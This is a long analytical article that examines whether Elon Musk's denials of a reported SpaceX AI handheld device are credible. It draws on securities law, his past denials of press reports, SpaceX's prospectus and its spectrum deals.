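Musk's February denial, written in the present tense, said only that SpaceX was not developing a phone. The sources had said that SpaceX had plans, and a company can have plans for years before anyone works on them, so the two statements could both be true. TechRadar read Musk's two posts similarly, taking the first to describe a device he might like to make one day and the second to make clear that nobody was working on it yet.

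The claim about "years" is harder to reconcile with what Musk told Rogan in 2024. If the three people were right, SpaceX may already have had phone plans when he said, "We're not doing a phone." But PolitiFact presents that conversation as one about Tesla, and Musk often says "we" without specifying which company he means. If he meant Tesla, his answer could have been true even if SpaceX had phone plans.

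SpaceX also had a business reason to play down a phone, because it sells its direct-to-cell service through mobile network operators. Roulette quotes Armand Musey, president of the consultancy Summit Ridge Group, as saying that if Starlink made a phone and competed with the operators, other operators would avoid using it, much as rival carmakers would avoid buying tyres from General Motors. That gives Musk a motive to deny a phone project that exists, but it is equally a reason for SpaceX not to start one.

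### Whether "not a phone" leaves room for an AI device

Musk's February denial does not rule out the reported device. He said SpaceX was not developing "a phone", and the Journal described what MacRumors quotes as a "handset-like device". A device for talking to Grok, with no phone number and no calls, would fit both statements. It would also fit Musk's forecast that the coming devices would not be phones in the traditional sense.

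He did not use the word "phone" consistently, though. In January he answered a question about a Starlink phone by describing an AI device, and he compared it with "current phones", as if it would be a newer kind of phone. In the Rogan interview he expected people to keep calling such devices phones. So he might well have meant to include an AI handset when he said "phone" a week later. His words can also be read as leaving such a handset out, but nothing he said shows that he intended this.

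Musk's July denial leaves no such gap, because he did not say "phone" and the report he was answering was about an AI device. Readers who explain away "utterly false" by saying the device was not really a phone are applying his February wording to his July reply. Tom's Hardware instead extends the denial to phones, reading it as confirmation that SpaceX is still not developing a smartphone-like device. The Journal had not called the device a smartphone, and Musk had not said what SpaceX was or was not developing.

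The February statement is therefore easier to test. If SpaceX was working on a phone at the time, Musk was wrong. The July reply is broader and more emphatic, but testing it requires first deciding what Musk was calling false.

Saleem offers another reason to doubt the denial. If SpaceX were trying to catch up with OpenAI, which is working on its own devices, it would want to keep the project secret. That is a real motive to lie, and it makes the denial weaker evidence, but it doesn't make the denial evidence that the device exists. Saleem also suggests that the speed of the denial fed speculation about the device. This reasoning is flawed because if a quick denial counts as a sign that the device exists, and silence would have looked like confirmation, then nothing Musk could have said would count against the story.

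### The legal weight of a denial

Musk made the two denials in different legal settings. SpaceX was private in February, but by July it was publicly traded, and he was speaking as its chief executive about a report that might affect its share price.

The main rule here is Rule 10b-5 of the US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. It prohibits untrue statements of a "material" fact in connection with buying or selling securities. The rule also covers private shares, but a false statement can reach far more buyers and sellers once a stock is on an exchange. Other rules govern what a company may show investors before an IPO.

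The leading case on denials of this kind is *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), which the US Supreme Court decided after a dispute over a merger. Basic Incorporated made heat-resistant materials for the steel industry. A larger company, Combustion Engineering, began talking to it about a merger in September 1976. Over the next two years or so Basic made three public statements that some of its shareholders later challenged as false or misleading:

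- In October 1977 its president told a Cleveland newspaper that no merger negotiations were under way.
- In September 1978 the company told the New York Stock Exchange that it knew of no development that would explain the heavy trading in its shares.
- In November 1978 it said much the same in a report to shareholders.

In December 1978 Basic's board accepted an offer of $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold after the first statement sued, arguing that the denials had kept the price down.

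The trial court found that no negotiations were under way at the time of the first statement, and held that the later talks were not material because they were not yet certain enough to lead to an agreement. The appeals court held that denying the talks made them material, even if they would otherwise have been too minor. The Supreme Court rejected both rules. It held that a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably see it as significantly changing the overall mix of information. If an event may or may not happen, a court has to weigh both how likely it is and how much it would matter to the company. The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to apply this test and did not decide whether Basic had broken the rule.

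The merger was a major event for Basic because a company that another buys out ceases to exist on its own, so even an uncertain prospect of a sale could matter a great deal to its shareholders. An early handheld prototype is a fairly minor event for SpaceX. If, for illustration, the device had a one-in-ten chance of going on sale and would add $20 billion to the company's value if it did, multiplying the two would give $2 billion, or about 0.1% of what SpaceX was worth at the IPO price. The Court asked for a judgement rather than a calculation, but the example shows why a device would have to be very promising, or fairly certain, to matter much to a company of this size.

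On the other hand, an investor might care less about the device's sales than about its effect on the rest of the business, such as giving Grok a way to reach customers without going through Apple. The Court also refused to treat plans as immaterial just because they are early. It suggested judging how likely a merger was by looking for signs of interest at the top of the company, such as board resolutions or instructions to bankers. For a device, the equivalents might be an approved budget or a contract with a manufacturer. According to other outlets' accounts of the Journal's report, its sources described neither.

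This does not imply that Musk broke the rule. Besides materiality, a claim requires a false or misleading statement and proof that the speaker acted with intent. Whether Musk's statement was false is in dispute.

The law can help in judging how far to believe Musk. The Court noted in a footnote that "no comment" generally counts as silence, and that silence is not misleading unless the company has a duty to speak. Musk therefore had a safe alternative to a false denial, and SpaceX's press office was already using it. The Court also accepted, with two of the six participating justices dissenting, that investors in a public market can usually be presumed to rely on the share price, and through it on the company's public statements. A shareholder would therefore not need to have seen a post on X to sue over it. Both points give the head of a listed company reason to be careful, which makes the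 July denial somewhat better evidence than the February one.

The threat of a lawsuit probably adds little to the credibility of Musk's denial, however. The Court said explicitly that a false statement about an insignificant fact does not break the rule. If the device was a minor experiment, as its early stage suggests, Musk had little to fear legally from denying it. The threat would make his denial much more credible if the project were large and close to launch, but even the Journal's sources did not claim that it was.

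## How Musk's earlier denials of press reports turned out

Musk has denied many press reports about his companies, and in some cases later events have shown who was right. In each of the ten episodes below, from September 2023 to May 2026, the Journal, Reuters, Bloomberg, the *Financial Times* or CNBC published a report that relied on unnamed sources, and Musk publicly rejected it. A report counts as borne out if its main claim proved right, even if Musk's denial was accurate on some detail.

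| Date | Report | Musk's words | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | The Journal: Tesla is in early talks about a factory in Saudi Arabia | "utterly false" | Unresolved |
| November 2023 | Bloomberg: SpaceX is discussing a Starlink IPO as soon as 2024 | "false" | Denial borne out |
| January 2024 | Bloomberg, then the *Financial Times*: xAI is raising money | "simply not accurate"; "xAI is not raising capital" | Report borne out |
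| April 2024 | Reuters: Tesla has cancelled its $25,000 car | "Reuters is lying" | Report borne out |
| September 2024 | The Journal: Tesla and xAI have discussed a licensing deal | "not accurate" | Unresolved |
| May 2025 | The Journal: Tesla's board has looked for a new chief executive | "deliberately false article" | Unresolved |
| September and November 2025 | CNBC: xAI is raising $10 billion, then $15 billion | "Fake news"; "false" | Report borne out |
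| December 2025 | The Journal: a share sale would value SpaceX at $800 billion | "not accurate" | Report borne out |
| April 2026 | Bloomberg: SpaceX is aiming for an IPO valuation above $2 trillion | "BS" | Partly each |
| May 2026 | Bloomberg: SpaceX has cut that target to at least $1.8 trillion | "False" | Partly each |

### The cancelled Tesla car

On 5 April 2024 Reuters, citing three sources and company documents, reported that Tesla had dropped plans for an all-new $25,000 car, which investors called the Model 2. Within minutes, Musk accused Reuters of lying, and Reuters stood by the story, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk says Reuters 'lying' in reporting Tesla scrapped plan*.

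A year later, Reuters reported that Musk's post had confused some senior Tesla managers so much that they asked him whether he had changed his mind. He told them the $25,000 EV project was still canceled, according to people with knowledge of the matter. The Financial Express also ran the article, as *Tesla executives questioned Musk after he denied killing $25,000 EV project* (2025).

That account is Reuters supporting its own reporting, again with unnamed sources, so Tesla's later actions are better evidence. Musk had promised a car designed from scratch on a new platform, but within weeks of the denial Tesla told investors that its more affordable models would use its existing production lines. In April 2025 Tesla's engineering chief, Lars Moravy, said the affordable models would "resemble in form and shape the cars we already make". Fortune (2025) noted that the last supposed spy photographs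 of the small car dated from early 2023.

Most readers would take Musk's post that "Reuters is lying" to mean that the car was still coming, and it wasn't. Some Tesla executives saw no problem with the post, however, and one person told Reuters that the company keeps its product plans flexible. Gary Black, a fund manager who held Tesla shares, didn't take the post as a denial, since Musk's brief comments "can be about anything".

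SpaceX's stock market listing is a weaker reason to trust Musk's July 2026 denial than it would be with most chief executives. Tesla was already listed in 2024, and some executives told associates they feared the post would get him into trouble with the Securities and Exchange Commission. He was already bound by a settlement with the regulator, over a 2018 post about taking Tesla private, that requires a lawyer to check some of his posts about the company. According to people familiar with his thinking, he has told associates that he doesn't post anything that needs approval.

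### xAI's fundraising

At least four times, Musk has denied reports of xAI raising money. The denials came in two pairs. In January 2024 Bloomberg reported that xAI had secured $500 million towards a goal of $1 billion, at a valuation of $15 billion to $20 billion. Musk denied it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk denies report indicating his AI startup, xAI, has raised $500M* (2024). The following week the *Financial Times* reported talks to raise up to $6 billion, with family offices in Hong Kong among the possible investors. Musk went further in his response, writing that he had "had no conversations with anyone in this regard", according to The Express Tribune's *Elon Musk says his AI startup xAI not raising capital* (2024).

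Four months later xAI raised $6 billion. The Irish Times' *Elon Musk’s xAI raises $6bn in bid to challenge OpenAI* (2024), which carries the *Financial Times*'s text, reports the deal alongside the January denial. xAI may have started looking for money only after January, or other people may have held the talks while Musk personally had "no conversations". But the final sum matched the reported one, which would be quite a coincidence if the newspaper's sources had invented the talks. The May deal doesn't show whether Bloomberg's $500 million figure was right.

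The second pair came in autumn 2025. CNBC reported in September that xAI was raising $10 billion, and Wealth Professional's *Musk denies xAI's $10 billion fundraising claim* quotes Musk's full answer: "Fake news. xAI is not raising any capital right now." Bloomberg's *Musk’s XAI Raises $10 Billion at $200 Billion Valuation* (2025) cited a source saying that xAI had already raised the money, with the Qatar Investment Authority among the investors. If so, the second sentence of his answer could have been literally true because the fundraising was over.

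On 13 November CNBC reported that xAI had raised another $5 billion, bringing the total to $15 billion. Musk called this false, and xAI answered Reuters's request for comment with what looked like an automated message, "Legacy Media Lies" (The Star's *Elon Musk says report on xAI's $15 billion fundraise is 'false'* (2025)). Less than eight weeks later xAI (2026) announced that it had raised $20 billion, "exceeding the $15 billion targeted round size", and listed the Qatar Investment Authority among the investors.

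This is the clearest of the ten cases, because Musk's own company confirmed the report, including the figure he had rejected. At most, he was right about the timing, if CNBC treated money that xAI was still seeking as money it already had.

### The $800 billion share sale

The best example of a literally true but misleading denial is from December 2025. On 5 December the Journal reported that SpaceX was in talks over a sale of insider shares at an $800 billion valuation, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Said to Pursue Share Sale at $800 Billion Valuation* (2025). Musk replied the next day that press claims of SpaceX "raising money at $800B" were "not accurate", and that the company bought back shares twice a year so employees and investors could sell, according to the Financial Express' *Musk denies $800b SpaceX valuation reports* (2025).

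On 12 December SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, wrote to shareholders about a sale at $421 a share. Fortune (2025) put the resulting valuation at about $800 billion, roughly double July's. Storyboard18 (2025) reported that SpaceX, together with new and existing investors, would buy up to $2.56 billion of shares from existing shareholders. Musk was right that SpaceX was not raising money, because the proceeds would go to the sellers and SpaceX itself would be spending money to buy shares.

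According to Bloomberg's summary, the Journal had reported a sale of insider shares, and that sale took place at the price the Journal gave. Musk had corrected a looser version of the story in other coverage, not the Journal's report, but anyone who read only his post would have concluded that the $800 billion figure was wrong.

Three of his denials included phrases that limited what he was denying: "raising money", "right now" and "I have had no conversations". His July 2026 reply about the device has no such phrase.

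### The value of the IPO

Musk issued two related denials in the last weeks before the IPO. On 2 April, Bloomberg's *SpaceX Is Said to Target More Than $2 Trillion Valuation in IPO* (2026) reported that the company and its advisers were floating that figure to prospective investors. The influencer Mario Nawfal shared the story, and Musk called it "BS", according to Teslarati (2026), a news site that follows his companies. Eight weeks later, Bloomberg's *SpaceX Said to Cut IPO Value Goal to at Least $1.8 Trillion* (2026) reported that the company had lowered its target after talks with advisers and investors. Musk denied this too, in a one-word reply reported by NDTV (2026).

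Roytburg (2026) reported in *SpaceX reveals its share price and record valuation* that SpaceX announced a share price on 3 June that valued it at $1.77 trillion. That is below $2 trillion, which favours Musk on the April story, but it is also within 2% of the figure he had called false five days earlier.

Musk could have been right both times. If SpaceX never aimed for more than $2 trillion, Bloomberg was wrong in April, and there was no higher target to cut in May. But SpaceX could also have aimed that high in April and settled for less in June, as Bloomberg's sources described. No public document shows which happened. Bloomberg's May figure was so close to the outcome that its sources probably knew the company's plans, which makes their April figure easier to believe too.

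### The Starlink listing

The example most favorable to Musk is from November 2023, when Bloomberg reported that SpaceX was discussing a Starlink IPO as soon as 2024 and had been moving Starlink's assets into a separate unit that it would eventually spin off. The Star's *Elon Musk denies report of potential Starlink IPO in 2024* (2023) records his denial. The next month Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk says at SpaceX ‘we never think about the quarter’*, described him as in no rush to spin Starlink off because he saw life as a public company as a "tremendous distraction". Starlink had no IPO in 2024, and investors later got the chance to buy into it as part of SpaceX.

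Even this verdict is a little generous to Musk, because Bloomberg had reported discussions, and SpaceX may have held them before deciding against a separate listing. But the date given in the report passed without one, and Musk's statements in the meantime were consistent with his denial.

### Private talks with no public result

The three unresolved cases are all Journal stories about private conversations. In September 2023 the paper reported that Tesla was in early talks with Saudi Arabia about a factory. According to Fox Business' *Elon Musk denies report that Tesla in talks with Saudis*, the kingdom was offering Tesla the right to buy metals and minerals from other countries, including the Democratic Republic of Congo. Musk's answer began "Yet another utterly false article from WSJ", according to The New Arab's *Elon Musk says Saudi Arabia Tesla factory reports 'utterly false'* (2023).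 He used the phrase "utterly false" again nearly three years later, about the Journal's device story. The lack of a factory would not prove the 2023 report wrong, because early talks often come to nothing.

A year later the Journal reported that Tesla and xAI had discussed a deal in which Tesla would license xAI's models to help with its driver-assistance software and give xAI a share of the revenue. Musk gave an unusually full reply, which Teslarati (2024) reproduces. He said first that he hadn't read the article, then that xAI's models were far too large to run on the computer in a Tesla, and that Tesla had learned from xAI's engineers but had "no need to license anything".

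That is a good argument against signing such a deal, but it doesn't show whether anyone had discussed one. The companies' later dealings don't help much either. According to Electrek (2026), SpaceX's prospectus shows that Tesla invested $2 billion in xAI, a stake that became SpaceX shares after the merger, and that the companies have a non-binding agreement on a chip-making project called Terafab. Neither is the licence the Journal described, but if the two sides had discussed one and dropped it, there would be nothing to disclose.

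In the third case, from May 2025, the Journal reported that Tesla's board had contacted search firms about a successor to Musk. Robyn Denholm, who chairs the board, called this "absolutely false", and Musk denied it in harsher words, quoted in Cyprus Mail (2025). The Journal stood by its story, according to GDN Online's *Tesla chair denies report of plan to replace Musk as CEO*. Denholm was in a position to know whether the report was true, but Musk may not have been. The Journal said it was unclear whether he knew about the search, according to Axios' *Musk, Tesla chair slam report saying its board wants to replace him* (2025). A board that wanted to replace its chief executive might well not tell him, so his denial adds little to Denholm's.

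### Why the tally is weak evidence

The press was right in four of the ten cases and Musk in one. Each was partly right in two, and three are unresolved. For several reasons, this count does not reliably show that the reports Musk denies are usually true.

People remember a denial when it later looks bad. When Tom's Hardware covered the device dispute, it said Musk had denied true stories before and gave the Tesla car as its example, but did not mention the Starlink listing. A search for old denials tends to find the same few striking cases because other writers have kept repeating them, while a dull report that Musk denied correctly has probably been forgotten.

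The table also leaves out true reports that Musk did not deny. On 2 April 2026, the Associated Press reported from two unnamed sources that SpaceX had filed confidentially for an IPO (Condon and Sweet (2026), in *Elon Musk, world’s first trillionaire*). SpaceX's *Confidential Draft Submission No. 1 Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 30 March, confirms the filing. Musk's "BS" also came on 2 April, but he was replying to a post about Bloomberg's valuation, so the Associated Press story has no row in the table. Nobody can work out what share of true reports he denies without knowing how many such stories there are.

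Press reports are also easier to confirm than to disprove. A report that a company is raising money is confirmed when the money arrives, but a false report of private talks usually can't be disproved, since no event shows that a conversation did not take place. Musk's correct denials would therefore tend to end up among the unresolved cases, and his incorrect ones among the settled cases. The device story has the same problem because it describes a private showing of something that might never go on sale. That makes it much more like the three unresolved Journal stories than like the reports of xAI's funding rounds.

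The verdicts also depend on judgement. Suppose each "partly each" counts as half a win for the press. The press was then right in five cases out of ten if Musk was right in all three unresolved cases, and in eight if the Journal was. Counting xAI's two pairs of denials as four cases would change the totals again, but the four were hardly independent, since they all concerned the company's fundraising.

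### An illustration with assumed rates

A denial from a person who often denies true stories is still some evidence against a story if he is more likely to deny false stories than true ones. The numbers here are assumptions chosen to show the reasoning, and nobody has measured them.

Suppose that 80% of reports like the Journal's are right, and that Musk denies half of the true ones and 90% of the false ones. Out of 100 such reports, 80 are true and he denies 40 of them. The other 20 are false and he denies 18. Of the 58 reports he denies, 40 are true, so his denial lowers the chance that a report is right from 80% to about 69% (40 ÷ 58).

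By the same calculation, Musk ignores 42 of the 100 reports, and 40 of those, or about 95%, are true. On these assumptions, a reader would learn more from Musk's silence than from his denial, at least in the sense that he would leave few false reports undenied.

Other rates give quite different answers:

| Chance the report is right, before any denial | Share of true reports he denies | Share of false reports he denies | Chance the report is right, after a denial |
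|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 90% | 69% |
| 80% | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| 80% | 25% | 90% | 53% |
| 80% | 10% | 90% | 31% |
| 60% | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| 95% | 50% | 90% | 91% |

If he denies true and false reports equally often, a denial isn't evidence either way, and the chance that the report is right stays at 80%. If he often denies false reports but rarely denies true ones, a denial is strong evidence against the report and makes it more likely wrong than right. Only the ratio between the two rates matters. Someone who denied 10% of true reports and 18% of false ones would issue far fewer denials, but each one would also leave the chance at 69%.

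The ten cases can't establish that ratio, because they include only reports that Musk denied. He denied at least four true stories in two years, which makes the 10% row harder to accept, but even that depends on how many true stories he didn't deny. The probability before the denial, in the first column, matters as much as his habits, and it can differ between parts of a story. A reader might give 80% to the claim that SpaceX showed investors some kind of device and only 60% to the claim about its chip. If "utterly false" was aimed at both claims, Musk's denial would, with the same assumed habits, lower the first to 69% and the second to below 50%.

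## What company documents and network plans show

SpaceX's prospectus, published a few weeks before the Journal's report, describes the company's business at length. Buyers of SpaceX shares can sue over material errors in it, so it is better evidence on the subjects it covers than an anonymous source or a two-word post. However, an early prototype is the kind of thing a company may leave out.

### Phones and devices in the prospectus

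SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 1 June, doesn't mention a SpaceX phone or handheld device in its summary, growth plans or list of future markets, though it often refers to phones made by other companies. In AI, SpaceX planned to sell more Grok subscriptions and more advertising on X, win business and government customers, build data centres on the ground and in orbit, and design chips. It was also developing Macrohard, a system of software agents that would do office work on computers. The future markets listed include rocket travel between cities, space tourism and asteroid mining.

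SpaceX's documents list asteroid mining and warn that some of its plans need technology that does not exist, so the early stage of the reported device does not fully explain its absence. Secrecy might explain it. Musk has talked about the Moon and Mars for years, so repeating those ambitions revealed nothing new, but competitors would like to know about an unannounced device.

The market estimates are weak evidence against a settled plan to sell handsets. SpaceX puts the potential market for its phone service at $740 billion a year. It started from 8 billion connected mobile devices and an average of $8 a month each, which comes to $768 billion (8 billion × $8 × 12), so the $8 is probably rounded up. That market consists entirely of service fees, and the $760 billion estimate for consumer AI consists entirely of subscriptions. The full estimate is $28.5 trillion and has no category for sales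 of phones or other gadgets. SpaceX was trying to show investors as large a market as it could defend, and it counted every household outside China and Russia as a possible Starlink customer, so it could easily have added handset sales.

A few phrases in the company's documents seem more suggestive after the Journal's report. SpaceX planned to use its "hardware expertise", among other strengths, to gain more Grok subscribers. That could mean a device, but the hardware it describes elsewhere is rockets, satellites, Starlink dishes and data centres. It also planned to turn X into an "Everything App" with messaging, media, payments and banking. This matches the idea behind the reported device, but the plan was for an app that would run on any phone.

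SpaceX's chip plans could also fit a handheld, but they don't show that one is planned. One of the two chip types planned for Terafab, the factory project SpaceX shares with Tesla and Intel, would run AI models on devices rather than in data centres. The handheld built for neural nets that Musk described in January would need a chip like that. But SpaceX names Tesla's robots and vehicles as the main uses, and the device shown to investors reportedly had a Qualcomm Snapdragon chip.

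### Dependence on app stores

SpaceX warns that Apple and Google could suspend or remove its apps for breaking app store rules, including rules on content, and that this could materially limit its ability to distribute them. The warning appears in a passage about regulation, shortly after SpaceX describes Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes and investigations into sexualised images. Removal would be close to the condition Musk set in 2024 for making a phone.

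The passage gives SpaceX a motive to own a device, but every company with a popular app has the same motive, and very few of them build phones. SpaceX did not present hardware of its own as a remedy.

### How investors can see things before the public does

US law restricts what a company can tell investors while it prepares to sell shares, but it allows some private meetings. Rule 163B, which the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2019, lets a company of any size gauge large investors' interest before or after it files a prospectus. Lawyers call this "testing the waters". The rule covers qualified institutional buyers, which generally have at least $100 million invested in securities, and institutional accredited investors, a broader group that includes many organisations with more than $5 million in assets.

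The company doesn't have to file the slides or other materials it uses, but the regulator's staff can ask to see them. The law still treats what the company tells these investors as an offer of shares, so the company can be liable for misleading them. What it tells them also must not conflict with material information in the prospectus.

SpaceX had more than nine weeks for such meetings between submitting its first confidential draft on 30 March and opening the roadshow on 4 June, and the rule would have allowed earlier meetings too. It submitted a second draft on 7 May and filed publicly on 20 May, 15 days before the roadshow, which is the usual minimum for a company that starts with confidential drafts.

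A roadshow is less private, because a company that uses a recorded presentation in an IPO generally has to file it or make a version available to everyone. SpaceX offered a roadshow presentation on its IPO website, next to the prospectus and a factsheet. If that presentation had included the device, the device would have been public in early June, and the Journal's July report would not have been news. Live meetings can go into more detail than the public version, so SpaceX could still have shown the device during the roadshow period, but a private meeting is the more natural setting.

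The showing may also have been unrelated to the share sale. SpaceX had many private shareholders before June and could have shown them a project at an ordinary investor meeting. The Journal's phrase "other stakeholders" could also include banks. The cover of the 1 June draft alone names 23, all of which had reason to study the company closely.

### Why the prospectus could leave out a real prototype

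A prospectus that doesn't mention a device is compatible with a private showing of one. SpaceX's public and private accounts would have conflicted if it had told the public that it would never make a handset and then shown one to a pension fund.

A prospectus does not have to list every project. The regulator's rules ask for the status of new products under development if they are material to understanding the business. Until 2020 the rule mentioned prototypes, but only for important products that the company had already made public, and it did not require companies to reveal secrets if doing so would hurt them competitively. An unannounced device that might never go on sale falls well outside the old wording and probably outside the new one.

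The omission makes it less likely that the device was central to SpaceX's plans. If SpaceX had presented it to large investors as a major reason to buy the shares, leaving it out of the prospectus would have been a serious legal risk in a record share sale, because small investors would not have known about it. A side project could be left out without that risk, so the prospectus is more consistent with an early experiment or no device at all.

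SpaceX states that it has no direct contractual arrangements with handset manufacturers, which may suggest that it has no phone close to mass production. A phone at that stage would normally involve such contracts, though a few prototypes would not. But SpaceX was explaining how satellite features would get into other companies' phones, so the statement may not cover a factory that would assemble a SpaceX design. SpaceX also makes its own Starlink dishes and might not need an outside factory.

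### From partner to possible competitor

The best documentary evidence for a SpaceX handset comes from its phone service. In September 2025 SpaceX agreed to pay EchoStar, a US satellite and wireless company, about $17 billion for spectrum, the rights to use certain radio frequencies. In November it agreed to buy more for about $2.6 billion in shares. SpaceX says the agreements cover 65 megahertz of US spectrum and some global satellite rights. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, approved the transfer of the main licences on 12 May 2026, but SpaceX did not expect the purchase to close until November 2027.

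Semafor reported in May that the purchases had raised speculation that SpaceX might compete directly with the US phone companies. SpaceX's published position, however, was that it expected to keep working with mobile network operators. It had about 30 operators as partners, including T-Mobile in the United States. It charges them a fixed fee or a fee per user, and they typically sell the satellite service to their own customers as an add-on.

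The prospectus does not rule out broader plans. SpaceX wrote that it would compete to be customers' preferred connection wherever they live, and it discussed the obstacles to offering a "direct-to-consumer service" abroad on its own frequencies. Shotwell went further in remarks to investors that the *Financial Times* reported in late June, when she discussed selling phone service directly to US consumers.

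If that account is right, investors heard about a consumer plan in much more definite terms than the prospectus used. This makes it easier to believe they heard about a device in the same way. But a phone service is a different product from a phone, and most phone companies sell handsets that other companies designed.

The "Starlink Mobile" trademark filings add little evidence of a handheld device. In the United States, a company can apply for a trademark before it has anything to sell, as long as it genuinely intends to use the name. SpaceX also already sells its direct-to-cell service under that name, which gives it a reason to file even without a device.

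### What a phone needs to reach a satellite

The current satellites work with ordinary phones because the satellites make most of the adjustments needed, including correcting for the effect of their own speed on the signal. A satellite in low orbit moves at about 7.5 kilometres a second, which shifts the frequency of its signal just as a siren changes pitch when it passes. At 2 gigahertz the shift can reach about 50 kilohertz (2 billion hertz × 7.5 ÷ 300,000, the speed of light in kilometres a second). The narrow channels inside a typical 4G signal are only 15 kilohertz apart, so an uncorrected signal could be off by several channels. With the correction, the phone behaves as though it were connected to a distant mast.

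SpaceX plans to carry much more with its next satellites:

| | Satellites in use | Next satellites |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | About 650 in orbit, launched on Falcon rockets | From 2027, about 50 on each Starship |
| What they carry | Texts, light data, calls through apps | Broadband data, 5G, links for sensors and machines |
| Phones | Existing models | Many existing models, but new radio parts for full performance |

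The new parts belong mainly in the radio-frequency front end, which consists of the filters, amplifiers and switches between a phone's antenna and its modem. A front end handles only the frequency bands its maker designed it for. Many phones already support EchoStar's frequencies for use with masts on the ground. The satellite version of 5G uses separate band definitions, such as n252 and n256, and SpaceX wrote in June that no phone on sale had a front end that supported them for this service. With the satellite version, the phone also works out its own position, receives data about the satellite's orbit and corrects its timing and frequency accordingly.

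Phone makers have little reason to add parts for satellites that are not yet in orbit, but the service will not perform at its best until phones have them. SpaceX expected mobile operators to solve this, because they buy phones in huge numbers and can tell manufacturers what they want. A SpaceX handset would be another solution, since it could have the right front end from the first day and show other manufacturers what the network can do.

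SpaceX's engineers may well need test handsets in any case, and an investor who saw one could honestly describe it as a prototype phone. But the Journal's sources described a device for AI, and the detailed summaries don't mention a satellite link. A Snapdragon chip would not show whether the device was a test handset or an AI device, because the parts SpaceX described as missing are in the front end.

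A handset designed around SpaceX's planned US service on its next satellites would have had little to connect to in 2026. The service cannot start until those satellites are in orbit and the EchoStar purchase is complete, which by SpaceX's own forecast means November 2027 at the earliest. The company's Falcon rockets cannot carry the satellites, so any delay to Starship would push the date back.

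### Spectrum and Boost Mobile in autumn 2026

By autumn, SpaceX was acting much more like a future phone company. In early October it announced an $8 billion agreement to buy 800 MHz spectrum, according to *SpaceX eyes US carrier acquisition for its growing cellular ambitions* (Oberoi, 2026). SpaceX wanted to improve coverage indoors, where satellite signals are weak. Lower frequencies pass through walls more easily. Together with the EchoStar purchases, the agreement brought SpaceX's spectrum commitments to nearly $28 billion.

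A national phone network needs masts as well as spectrum. In early November, several outlets reported that SpaceX was in talks with EchoStar to buy its US phone company, Boost Mobile, or to make a separate deal for network access. Oberoi reported that SpaceX also wanted access to about 80,000 cell sites. According to Priyadarshini (2026), in *Musk’s SpaceX could finally launch its carrier service after buying Boost Mobile*, SpaceX turned to Boost after Verizon, T-Mobile and AT&T rejected it.

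Boost would bring millions of customers but would not free SpaceX from the large carriers. Boost leases capacity from AT&T and T-Mobile, and analysts doubted that SpaceX would inherit those agreements, de Looper (2026) reported on 4 November in *SpaceX's Boost Mobile talks still hinge on AT&T and T-Mobile*. Neenan (2026) reported the same doubts in *SpaceX Reportedly in Talks to Buy or Partner with EchoStar’s Boost Mobile*. The two companies were still reportedly in talks at that point. A purchase without the leases would have left SpaceX with Boost's customers but much less network to serve them.

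This reporting strengthens the view that Shotwell's reported remarks reflected a serious plan, although none of it is about a handset. A company that sells phone service could naturally sell phones too. These events can make the Journal's story more plausible, but they came months after the alleged showing and cannot establish whether SpaceX showed investors a device before June.

### The traces a phone leaves

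A phone becomes harder to hide as it gets closer to sale. In the United States, the most useful public record is the FCC's equipment authorisation. Nearly every device with a radio transmitter needs one before general sale, even if it uses only Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. The record includes the applicant's name and test reports that show which frequencies the device uses. The applicant can keep photographs and manuals confidential for a limited time, usually until around launch, and circuit diagrams for longer.

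| Trace | When it usually appears | Would an early prototype leave it? |
|---|---|---|
| FCC equipment authorisation | Shortly before sale | Usually not |
| Experimental radio licence | When a company tests unapproved equipment on the air | Possibly, if it tested a satellite or mobile link |
| Certification for mobile networks | In the months before launch | No |
| Bluetooth listing | Before sale | No |
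| Leaks from parts suppliers and factories | Once orders become large | Probably not |
| Trademark for a product name | At any time | No |

FCC rules allow some testing and demonstration of equipment that the agency has not yet authorised, and an empty case has no radio to authorise. A missing FCC record would therefore be almost no evidence against an early prototype in spring 2026, though it would be strong evidence against a launch next month.

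An experimental licence for SpaceX to test phones with its satellites would be routine, because the company already runs a satellite service for phones. An authorisation for a handheld with SpaceX as the applicant would be much stronger evidence of a device. It would prove that SpaceX had one by the application date, but it wouldn't establish what investors saw before the IPO.

### Would a device fit the plan too well?

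SpaceX's plans are consistent with a handheld, but they are weak evidence that it is building one. The company has an AI model, a social network that it wants to turn into an everything app, a satellite network and spectrum. A handheld could combine these and help SpaceX escape the app stores, which it has reason to do. But SpaceX would have most of these things whether or not it was building a handheld.

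SpaceX's purchase of spectrum is weak evidence that it had a handset project, because a satellite service for other companies' phones also needs spectrum. Suppose a reader starts with a 30% chance that SpaceX had such a project, and thinks the company was 95% likely to buy the spectrum with one and 85% likely without one. Learning of the purchase then raises the chance to only about 32%. These percentages are invented, but the chance will rise only slightly whenever the evidence is nearly as likely without a device as with one. A contract for thousands of handset screens would raise it much more, because SpaceX would have little other use for them.

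The report's close fit with SpaceX's plans may have helped a weak story spread. People who know what SpaceX owns can work out what a SpaceX phone would be like, so a description could sound accurate even if nobody had seen the device. The Snapdragon chip is harder to explain this way, because nobody would have guessed it from the plans.

The main argument against a SpaceX handset is Armand Musey's point from February that phone companies would avoid a partner that competes with them. In Fierce Network's *What the SpaceX IPO filing says about Starlink Mobile’s wireless ambitions*, Roy Chua, founder of the research firm AvidThink, said Starlink Mobile still needs operators for spectrum, distribution, billing, roaming, regulatory approvals and influence over device makers. SpaceX warned that losing these partnerships could seriously harm the business. On this view, a SpaceX handset would risk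 a working business for an uncertain one.

This objection is strong against a rival phone service but weaker against a device. Operators already sell phones from Apple and Samsung and might be glad to sell another. A company that takes over billing their customers would threaten them, but an AI handheld that used Wi-Fi or an operator's ordinary data plan would not do that. The objection has also weakened since June. SpaceX has reportedly looked for a network of its own, so it seems willing to annoy its partners. Oberoi notes that T-Mobile's parent, Deutsche Telekom, has publicly cast doubt on SpaceX's plans.

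That willingness doesn't show that SpaceX plans to make a handset. Boost already sells other companies' phones and could keep doing so under SpaceX.

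## How share prices moved

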